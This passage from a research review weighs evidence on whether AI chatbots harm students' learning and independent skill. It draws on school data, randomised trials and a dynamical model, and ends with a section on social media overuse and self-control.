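Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, lists three further weaknesses: students reported their own AI use, the study measured homework time only indirectly, and little is known about the quality of the exams. The criticism about homework time is fair, because the study counted all the time between opening an assignment and submitting it, whether or not the student was working. The criticism about exams is less serious. Teachers set the monthly tests and could have changed them as more students used AI, but in county-wide exams, where all schools used the same papers, the loss was 23%.

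Self-reported dates are a bigger problem. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for each app, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that errors in these dates matter little. If students had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started to fall before the reported start, but the scores did not fall early. Dates that were too early would only make the loss seem to build up more slowly. This argument is good for errors of a few months.

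It doesn't work for the earliest users. The researchers estimate that by early 2023, exam scores had fallen by around 25% among students who had started using AI five months before. One group reported starting in October 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022 and never offered it in mainland China. The Chinese chatbot Doubao came out in August 2023. Perhaps these students meant something else, such as the apps that find a stored answer when someone photographs a question. Or perhaps they gave the wrong date, but that can't explain why their scores had already dropped by a quarter when they had hardly any chatbots to use.

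Two of the study's best-known results rely on these early users. One is that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were adapting, and note that the loss also shrank in the group that started in October 2022. But if the early figures reflect something other than chatbots, there may have been no adaptation.

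The other result, the loss of 18% and 24% in entrance exams, comes from students who had used AI for at least two years by June 2025. They must have started by June 2023, before Doubao existed. The researchers observed each student's entrance exam only once or twice, so they could not check whether users and never-users had been following similar trends beforehand. The claim that the full harm takes two years to appear is therefore much less certain than the drop in monthly exams.

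The estimate for June 2025 avoids the problem because it covers students who started that January, when good Chinese chatbots were free and popular. Their loss of 16% is still a very large effect. It is about 0.55 SD on the single-subject scale, which would move a median student to about the 29th percentile.

The spread of the scores is also odd. Averaging a student's subjects roughly halves the SD, as Strömberg and colleagues note. How much averaging narrows the spread depends on how closely results in different subjects go together. If n subjects are equally spread out and the average correlation between them is r, then:

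SD of the average ÷ SD of one subject = √[(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n]

For the average of eight subjects to have half the spread of a single subject, the correlation between subjects (r) would have to be only 0.14. It is usually above 0.5, because students who are good at physics also tend to be good at maths and history. Differences in difficulty between teachers' own tests might explain the low correlation in the monthly exams, since they widen the spread in each subject but partly cancel out in the average. But averaging also halves the spread in the entrance exams, where every student in the province answers the same papers. This is a good reason for other researchers to check the raw data before anyone relies on the exact size of the loss, though it doesn't prove that the results are wrong.

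The study also covers only one county, with classes of 50 to 60 students and a school system built around two entrance exams. Homework may matter more there than in a school where teachers can give each student more attention. The Turkish trial assigned students at random and found a loss of similar size, so the direction of the effect is more likely to be right. The loss appeared within a 90-minute session in Turkey but was small in the first month in China. Strömberg and colleagues think this is because the Turkish students got a chatbot with the practice questions already loaded, whereas the Chinese students had to work out how to outsource their homework.

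### What the students who kept up their homework time show

About one in five of the longer-term users in China still spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework, as some non-users did. They scored about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, and got better marks for homework. Henkel takes this as a sign that they used AI for help rather than to do the work for them. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* goes further and concludes that AI "isn't harmful by default".

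This comparison holds homework time fixed, but that is one of the things AI changes. It misses any learning that students lose because they spend less time on homework when they use AI.

The comparison also hides a small loss. Non-users spent an average of 64 minutes on an assignment, and those who spent longer did better in exams, so a non-user who took only 55 minutes would usually score below average. The AI users in this group were about average before they started using AI, so if they now only match such a non-user, their scores have fallen slightly. Strömberg and colleagues do report small losses among users who kept up their homework time.

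These students show that it's possible to use AI without learning much less, but not that AI helps students learn, because their homework improved and their exam results didn't. They may also differ from other students in ways that nobody measured, such as having parents who check on them. If parents' supervision protects them, schools could ask other parents to watch homework time. If the difference is that they know how to learn with a chatbot, requiring other students to sit at a desk for an hour wouldn't help much.

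AI also seems to have ended the longest homework sessions. Six months after the students in the study started using it, none of them spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment.

### Experiments in which AI helped

In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues published a trial with students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The students learned one topic in a class built around solving problems together, and another at home with an AI tutor. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time.

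Strömberg and colleagues argue that the trial by Kestin's team doesn't contradict their own results, because it involved a carefully designed tool and highly motivated students. The trial also compared the tutor with a lesson rather than with homework that students did on their own. A tutor that replaces a lesson still makes students work through the problems, which they don't have to do when a chatbot writes their homework. The trial covered only two topics and tested students soon afterwards, so it doesn't show what they would remember a year later.

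Good tutoring tools are already available in China at little or no cost, yet most students in the county study chose general chatbots that just give the answer. A trial can measure how a tool affects people who use it as intended, but outside a trial, students can instead use a free program that finishes the assignment in seconds.

Ordinary chatbots can also help students learn, at least under supervision. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates at Middlebury College studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Those who had used AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

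The results may differ from those in Turkey and China partly because of what students did with the time they saved. Students in the Middlebury experiment worked in a supervised room for a fixed period, and they spent less of it writing and more of it reading and looking things up. A teenager who finishes an assignment 19 minutes early at home can stop studying.

### A chatbot for proof homework

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for AI tutors from a field experiment at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers gave 153 students in a course on mathematical proofs access to two tools. One was a chatbot instructed to offer hints and avoid full solutions. The other commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. The researchers randomly assigned students to get both tools after either the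 first or the second midterm exam.

When only the early group had the AI tools, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for the first midterm, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −5.60 to +0.66).

That interval leaves almost no room for a useful gain, since its upper limit of 0.66 points is only about 0.05 SD. It allows a moderate loss, but not one as large as in Turkey, because 17% of the average score here would be about 12 points. Because the late group could still use ChatGPT or anything else for its homework, the experiment measures the effect of adding these two tools, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

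After the second midterm, everyone had access to the chatbot, and each additional 100 messages a student sent it was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam. Chen and colleagues suspect that heavy users were letting the chatbot do their reasoning. But less confident students sent more messages, and they may have been struggling more than others with the same earlier grades. Using the feedback tool was not associated with lower scores.

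Chen and colleagues recommend against using a chatbot as a tutor, which goes further than their evidence. Every student received both a chatbot and a feedback tool and chose which to use, so the study can't show which is better for learning. That would require a trial that gave some students only the chatbot and others only the feedback tool.

Their sample conversations do show how hints can fail. When one student replied "I don't know, tell me", the chatbot supplied the next step, and gave away more when the student pressed again. In another conversation, a student asked why a method for counting card hands gave the wrong answer. The chatbot said the method counted some hands more than once, when the method actually left some out. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, like the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but are also better at doing the whole assignment.

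Chen and colleagues describe a 90-minute experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which programming students showed a similar pattern. Students scored higher on the exercise when they used either an AI tutor that gave hints or unrestricted ChatGPT, but they did not know significantly more afterwards than students who used neither.

### School records and reviews

Grades and online learning records let researchers study the effects of AI without asking students whether they used it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley analysed more than 500,000 grades and found that the share of top A grades in courses with a lot of writing or programming had risen by 13 percentage points since ChatGPT's release, according to The Decoder. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, and supervised exams showed no comparable gain. This is good evidence that homework grades are now a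 less reliable measure of what students know, but it doesn't show that students learn less than they used to, because exam results should then have fallen.

The education reporter Jill Barshay describes a study of millions of interactions with ALEKS, an online maths programme, in which students finished faster and apparently learned less. One of the researchers, Rismanchian, felt unable to write without ChatGPT after using it for several months to polish English prose. Rismanchian stopped using it for prose but still uses AI to write code.

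Meta-analyses can't yet do much to settle the disagreements between studies on this question. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which produced credible evidence of cause and effect. Riley also reports that a publisher retracted a prominent meta-analysis claiming massive learning gains from AI after people had viewed it 400,000 times.

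A more cautious meta-analysis, by Maier and colleagues, combines 23 studies of AI coding assistants. According to The Commonplace (2026), a research newsletter, it found a moderate gain in productivity (g = 0.33) and a small gain in learning (g = 0.14) that wasn't statistically significant. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.) The results also varied a lot between settings, so an average near zero could combine real gains in some studies with losses in others. The meta-analysis covers only programming, so it can't show whether a twelve-year-old learns less by using a chatbot for geography homework.

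The result of a meta-analysis also depends on which test it uses to measure learning. In the Turkish trial, the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%.

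## When does help from AI weaken ability, and when does it build it?

AI seems to weaken people's ability when it does the part of a task they would have learned from. People who do that part themselves tend to perform about as well without AI afterwards as people who never had it, and occasionally better. Randomised trials provide fairly good evidence of the harm. The evidence that asking for hints instead of answers prevents it is weaker, because in most studies people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may already have been better at the task.

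### Why a full answer can prevent learning

To work out 5/6 − 1/3, a student has to remember that the fractions need a common denominator, turn 1/3 into 2/6, subtract, and simplify 3/6 to 1/2. Remembering the method makes it easier to remember next time, and a mistake shows the student which step they haven't mastered. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people learn more from recalling or working out an answer than from reading it. A student who copies "1/2" from a chatbot gets the mark but doesn't practise any of these steps.

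A chatbot that shows every step doesn't fully solve this problem. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fluent explanation can make students feel they understand a method they have never applied.

Quick answers may also reduce how long people are willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that once an AI has solved several problems in seconds, working alone starts to feel slow. Students then ask the AI sooner, which makes working alone feel slower still. They also don't find out how much they can do themselves, so they may give up on problems they could have solved.

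But people can also learn from good examples, with less effort. In an experiment reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them high-quality examples. They put in less effort during practice, yet later wrote better letters without the tool than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors. Unlike the answer to a fraction problem, a good letter can teach a beginner things that apply to the next one.

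### What happens when the AI is taken away

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each, one group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other without AI. In the two experiments on fractions, the AI already had the solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the AI, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

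| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Effect size (d) | Skipped, AI vs no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% vs 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% vs 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% vs 1% |

The first experiment has a serious selection problem. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That worked in the group without AI, but people in the other group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Liu and colleagues dropped 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, including those who failed an attention check.

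This could explain nearly all of the 17-point gap. If both groups began with the same share of people who would have failed to qualify, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group should have been excluded. If those 44 solved 10% of the final problems and the AI harmed no one, the AI group would have averaged about 59%. It actually averaged 57%.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. Everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used it to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it when they removed the AI, in case losing a sidebar was distracting. They excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points, with a 95% confidence interval for d from −0.36 to −0.03, so the true effect could be moderate or almost nothing.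 The gap in skipping could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People answered five for practice and then three alone. The gap was larger again, and it remained when Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. But the experiment was small, and a gap of 13 percentage points on three questions is only 0.4 of a question per person.

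The evidence for reduced persistence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from the first experiment, which had a selection problem, and the small third one. The largest and best-controlled experiment found no significant difference in skipping. Participants also received a flat fee of about three dollars, so they had nothing to gain by persisting. Someone who skips a fraction problem under those conditions might still work hard on one that counts towards a degree.

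The AI group probably scored lower because it hadn't warmed up, while the group without AI had. The AI users hadn't lost a skill, since people don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. One of the three final fraction problems exactly repeated a practice problem, which helped anyone who had worked it out minutes earlier. Missing ten minutes of practice once does little harm, but the study of the online maths programme ALEKS suggests that the harm could add up for a student who misses it every day.

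### People who ask for answers and people who ask for hints

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group without AI | – | 77% | 7% |

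Differences in prior ability could explain why people who asked the AI for answers scored 12 points lower than the comparison group (65% against 77%), and could also hide any harm from asking for hints. The people who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the comparison group. Both groups had practised without AI, so those who ignored it were probably better at fractions from the start. The groups didn't differ significantly on the earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems. If the strongest people ignore the AI, those who ask it for answers will be weaker than average even if the AI does no harm.

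The random assignment allows a better estimate. Suppose the AI affected only the people who used it for answers. They then account for the whole six-point loss across the AI group:

loss among answer-seekers = average loss ÷ share who sought answers = 6 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 10 points

This is close to the simple comparison, but it holds only if asking for hints had no effect. The answer-seekers lost more than 10 points if hints helped people, and less if hints also did some harm. In Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers, people who asked only for explanations also did fairly well, and the same doubt applies to them.

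### Changing how people ask for help

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly varying the kind of help people get or how easily they get it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and cost 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents) in another. A third group had no help.

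The group with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average and the group with expensive help 3.3 times, but with only 124 people in the analysis, even this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. All three groups improved with practice. The group without help improved most, by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for the group with expensive help and 1.32 for the group with cheap help. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but these differences could also be due to chance. In the final round, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group with cheap help was slower.

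Wu and colleagues also measured how much of their time on a puzzle people spent working alone before asking for help. People who worked alone for longer improved more, but the number of requests made no difference. Each extra minute of working alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round. If working alone causes the improvement, people could ask for help often and still learn, as long as they tried each puzzle first. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to wait, and people who enjoy logic puzzles may both wait longer and improve faster.

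Maier and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 704 British adults practising fractions. Their assistant offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. After each problem, some participants saw a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had received no help or only guidance, 5 if they had received an intermediate result, and 1 if they had received the full answer.

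| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on final test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The two groups that got feedback had roughly half the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and about 50% higher odds of solving a test problem (1.51) than the two AI groups that didn't. The latter corresponds to an increase in the average test score from 60% to about 66%. Both confidence intervals (0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33) only just include no effect. Maier and colleagues call both results significant because they had decided in advance to test for a change in one direction only. With ordinary two-sided tests, both would narrowly have missed the 5% threshold. The result is promising, but another team should replicate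 it before anyone builds a product around it.

The points made people use the assistant less but didn't improve their test scores, so cutting AI use is not enough to improve learning. Someone who stops asking for hints but still asks for the full answer when stuck has given up the more useful kind of help. The feedback seems to have worked by breaking a habit. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

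People who had AI and no other intervention did not score significantly lower than people without AI. Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant did less harm because people had to ask for the full answer, which fewer than 40% of this group did. That explanation is plausible, but the trial was too small to confirm it, because it was designed to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and Liu's better-controlled experiment had found an effect of only 0.2.

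### How people talk to the assistant

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, by Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), looks more closely at what people write to an AI. In one of its two studies, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. An AI coach would tell them the best move if they asked. They then played two similar endgames without the coach.

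One player asked the assistant where to play, then typed "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. The player won with 33 of the 64 discs, but averaged only 24 when playing alone. Another player kept explaining which move they were considering and why. These explanations allowed the assistant to detect that the player had forgotten that diagonal lines count, and the player later averaged 36 discs alone.

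The full data show the same pattern. People who more often explained their thinking did better alone afterwards (a correlation of +0.36). People who more often asked for the move did better while they had the assistant (+0.38) but worse alone afterwards (−0.22). The people who did best with the assistant tended to do worse without it, so, as in the Turkish maths trial, success with AI was a misleading sign of what people had learned.

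Li and colleagues describe these as associations. People who explain their thinking may simply be paying more attention to the board. The researchers adjusted for players' own ratings of their skill and for whether their first move, made before the assistant appeared, was good. This barely changed the results, but those measures predicted performance poorly even among people who never had AI, so the adjustment can't rule out a difference in ability or interest.

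Li and colleagues also had 100 people play all three endgames without AI. On average, people who had used the assistant did no better or worse than this group when playing alone. But those who had explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages averaged 1.8 more discs per game than the group without AI (d = 0.59). The assistant may have built their ability, or they may have been attentive players who would have done just as well without it.

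One part of the study does show cause and effect. Li and colleagues rewrote real messages and sent them to the assistant again with everything else unchanged. Asking directly for the next move produced more direct answers, while asking whether the last move had been a mistake produced more description of the board. The way people ask therefore affects how instructive a general-purpose assistant's help is, although the study didn't test whether teaching people to ask differently would improve their play.

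### Designs that keep people working

Designers can make people more likely to do the useful part of the work. The most direct way is to withhold answers, as the guided tutor in the Turkish trial did. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer learning modes that ask guiding questions. But Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. Users can also avoid the restriction by switching to an ordinary chatbot.

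Another option is to ask people to think before the AI produces anything. Kewenig and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, tested this with 297 people who wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, half of them had to fill in panels about their audience, their goals and the parts of the task before the AI wrote a draft. This group's first briefs were slightly better than the other group's, by 0.29 standard deviations, and their second briefs, which they wrote without the panels, were still better by 0.21.

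Everyone still had the AI for the second brief, so the study shows that people learned to direct an AI better, but it doesn't show that they became better writers without it. Kewenig and colleagues also cite a study that is closer to what a school would want to know. In that study, students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI gained no immediate advantage, but improved most on a later task without AI.

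Because of the extra thinking, people with the panels took 28 minutes over the first brief instead of 16. They wrote better briefs, but found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. A company that judges its assistant by user ratings could easily remove a feature like this.

### Brain activity and surveys

The best-known study in this area is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They divided 54 adults into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote three essays over four months and had 20 minutes for each. While writing, they wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

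The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This is unsurprising, since people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted.

EEG connectivity measures how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. Low connectivity during the task suggests that people using ChatGPT were doing less of the mental work of writing, or different work. It doesn't show any damage. Someone on a bus has a lower heart rate than someone on a bicycle, but the bus hasn't weakened their heart. High connectivity isn't always better, because brain activity often falls as people become good at a task.

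The fourth session comes closer to testing for a lasting effect. Eighteen of the participants returned and swapped conditions, so nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues found that these nine remained less engaged than people who had written without tools all along, and called this "cognitive debt". But the comparison group had already written without tools three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time in the study. Their brain activity may therefore reflect practice they had missed rather than an ability they had lost. Nine people are also too few to rule out ordinary differences between individuals.

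Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the study in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They question its small sample, its EEG analysis and whether others could reproduce the results. They also object to inconsistent reporting and limited transparency, and recommend interpreting some results more conservatively. Reproducibility matters because this kind of EEG analysis compares hundreds of pairs of electrodes, and some pairs will differ between small groups by chance.

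Surveys of critical thinking have larger samples but are even less able to show causation. In 2025 Michael Gerlich published a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom in which heavier AI users had much lower critical-thinking scores (r = −0.68). For two groups of equal size, that correlation is equivalent to a d of about 1.9, which is several times the effects in Liu's experiments and far too large to plausibly come from AI alone. Younger people used AI more and had lower scores, so age may explain some of the link. The questions used to measure AI use and critical thinking may also overlap, which would inflate the link, as in research on short-form video.

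Also in 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about times they had used AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own skills reported more. Workers also described spending less effort on producing material and more on checking and combining it. These are workers' own accounts of what they do when AI is available, so they don't show how well the workers can think without it. Checking less can also be sensible if the AI is reliable at the task, just as few people check a calculator's answers.

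### Can reliance and skill loss feed each other?

A person who loses some skill may rely on AI more and therefore lose more skill. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes this "cognitive debt cycle", which was proposed in a survey of 299 science and engineering students. In the trial by Maier and colleagues, less confident people asked for full answers more often, which is one part of the cycle. No study has yet followed people long enough to observe the whole cycle.

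Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) explore the idea mathematically in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Their model divides human ability into fluid intelligence (X), which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence (Y), which is knowledge and learned skill. In the equations, dX/dt means how fast X is changing:

dX/dt = μ_x + (β_x + ω_x × H) × X + (γ_xy + ω_xy × H) × Y

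dY/dt = μ_y + (β_y + ω_y × H) × Y + (γ_yx + ω_yx × H) × X

ε × dZ/dt = Z × (1 − Z ÷ Z_max), where Z_max = K₀ + κ_x × X + κ_y × Y

H = R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1), where R = Z ÷ C and C = 100 + (X + Y − 200) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | Fluid and crystallised intelligence, on an IQ-type scale | 87.7 and 104.5 at rest without AI | Follows from the assumed values below |
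| μ_x, μ_y | Constant inputs to each ability | 8.37 and 2.13 | Chosen to fit an assumed path of ageing |
| β_x, β_y | How fast each ability fades, in proportion to its level | −0.244 and −0.155 | Chosen in the same way |
| γ_xy | How much knowledge supports reasoning | 0.125 | Chosen in the same way |
| γ_yx | How much reasoning adds to knowledge | 0.161 | Chosen in the same way |
| Z, Z_max | AI capability and its ceiling | 51.9 at the start if K₀ is 0 | Benchmark scores of a 2025 model |
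| K₀ | Part of the ceiling that doesn't depend on people | Varied | Not measured |
| κ_x, κ_y | How much human ability raises the ceiling | 0.220 and 0.312 | Set to reproduce the benchmark value |
| C, r | Combined human ability, and the correlation between X and Y used to calculate it | C = 95.7 at the start, r = 0.65 | C is calculated, r is fixed |
| R, H | AI capability relative to people, and the resulting strength of AI's influence from 0 to 1 | 0.54 and 0.08 at the start if K₀ is 0 | Calculated |
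| ω_x, ω_y, ω_xy, ω_yx | How much AI at full influence would change each of the four coefficients | Varied | Not measured |
| ε | A small number that makes AI change much faster than people | Close to 0 | Assumed |

The model has no variable for how much a person uses AI. H comes closest, because it rises as AI becomes more capable relative to people. This creates a feedback loop in which a fall in X and Y lowers C, which tends to raise R and H. Any harmful effect of AI then gets stronger, and X and Y fall further.

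Jolakoski and colleagues examine a case in which AI weakens only the step where reasoning builds knowledge, with ω_yx set to −1.5 times γ_yx and the other effects set to zero. Suppose K₀ is 10. At the start, AI capability is 62 and R is 0.65, so H is about 0.15. This lowers reasoning's contribution to knowledge from 0.161 to 0.161 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.15), or 0.125. People then accumulate less knowledge, which gives their reasoning less support. As both fall, H rises to 0.24 and the contribution drops further, to 0.103. The decline stops when X is about 62 and Y is about 55.

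Holding H at its starting value switches off the feedback and shows how much it adds:

| K₀ | AI capability at the start | Where people end up without the feedback | Where people end up with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | X = 77, Y = 84 | X = 77, Y = 83 |
| 10 | 62 | X = 70, Y = 70 | X = 62, Y = 55 |
| 12 | 64 | X = 69, Y = 67 | No resting point; knowledge keeps falling |

The feedback hardly matters when AI is weak, but it makes the loss much worse when AI is slightly stronger, and above a K₀ of 11.98 the decline never stops. Jolakoski and colleagues find that as K₀ approaches this threshold, people's abilities would recover more and more slowly from small setbacks.

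However, the collapse depends on an extreme assumption. The model sets ω_yx to −1.5 times γ_yx, so at full influence AI would make reasoning subtract from knowledge. With a multiplier of −1, reasoning would simply add nothing to knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues find no collapse from this effect alone, within the range of AI capability they examine, until the multiplier reaches about −1.23. The model also assumes that the ceiling on AI capability depends partly on human ability, so AI gets worse when people do.

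The same equations with different signs can predict that AI makes people more able. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster, by a fraction n of the normal rate when AI has its full influence, but strengthens the step from reasoning to knowledge by a fraction p. If p is less than n, people end up with less reasoning ability and less knowledge. If p is between n and 1.89 times n, they gain knowledge but lose some reasoning ability. If p is more than 1.89 times n, they gain both, because the extra knowledge strengthens their reasoning more than AI weakens it.

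Another model, *Cognitive Debt* (2026), is closer to what experiments can measure. It tracks a person's unaided ability as they choose what share of demanding steps to hand to AI and how much to practise deliberately without it. Using AI only as a tutor or to check one's own work counts as handing over nothing. Maier and colleagues recorded the share of problems on which people asked for the full answer, which is a rough measure of the share of steps they handed over.

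Nobody has measured the effects of AI that decide which of these outcomes occurs. The only real data Jolakoski and colleagues used are an AI model's benchmark scores. They chose the human values to fit an illustrative life in which fluid intelligence falls from 100 at age 20 to 88 at age 60, while crystallised intelligence rises from 100 to 105. They know of no record that follows people's abilities through years of AI use. The trials can't provide these measurements because they test people minutes after they lose the AI, while the ω values describe how AI changes the growth and decline of ability from year to year.

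## Do feeds and AI assistants reduce people's control over their own choices?

Many people spend more time on social media than they want to, and one experiment suggests that poor self-control accounts for a sixth to a third of their use. People often accept wrong answers from AI assistants, but they become more careful when they quickly find out which answers were wrong. Studies of individuals do little to confirm or refute the prediction that whole societies will lose control to AI.

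People use "loss of agency" to describe three different problems. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of agency, which centres on whether people set their own goals and can plan how to reach them. A person who means to go to bed at 11 p.m. but scrolls until 1 a.m. has a goal but doesn't carry it out. A person who adopts a chatbot's opinion of their partner may carry out every plan they make, but the goal behind those plans may not be their own. In a country that no longer needed workers, people could have clear goals and good plans but no power to achieve them.

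### Using social media more than planned

Economists call a product addictive if using it today makes people want it more tomorrow (habit formation) and people use it more than they would have chosen in advance (a self-control problem).

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested whether social media use is habit-forming in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. If use were not habit-forming, it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

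To measure self-control, the researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which the phone enforced. Although they weren't paid to set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for limits, because they could stop using an app whenever they wanted.

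The most quoted result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate comes from a mathematical model that combines the two results. Removing the self-control problems cuts use by 22 minutes a day at first. Lower use then weakens the habit, which reduces use further, and the model predicts that the reduction would eventually reach 48 minutes. The 26 minutes beyond the measured 22 depend on assumptions about how habits fade.

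Both figures also depend on the assumption that people's plans show what they really want. This assumption is reasonable for people who will pay to be held to their plans, but someone who plans an evening of study may underestimate how much rest they need.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment took place in 2020, before short-form video spread to most platforms, and the average participant was 34, so the figures may be too low for teenagers today. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, so an app that merely offered limits would probably have had less effect.

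In the phone-blocking trial, only about a quarter of participants kept mobile internet off for most of two weeks. The limits were much more popular, which suggests that most people want to use their phones less but not give them up.

The brief estimates that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Its estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users are much larger, from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. By this measure, people overuse social media but are still much better off with it.

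### When users would prefer a platform not to exist

Researchers usually estimate a platform's value by asking people how much money they would need to leave it while everyone else stays. But a student may want $50 to leave Instagram mainly because her friends arrange their parties there. Her answer then reflects how much she wants to avoid being left out, a problem she wouldn't have if Instagram didn't exist.

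Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the two in experiments with college students. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their own TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. They then asked how much students would need to be paid, or would pay, to have other students at their university deactivate too. The answers could have real financial consequences, so students had a reason to be honest. The table shows the averages from the 2023 working paper.

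| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

On this second measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

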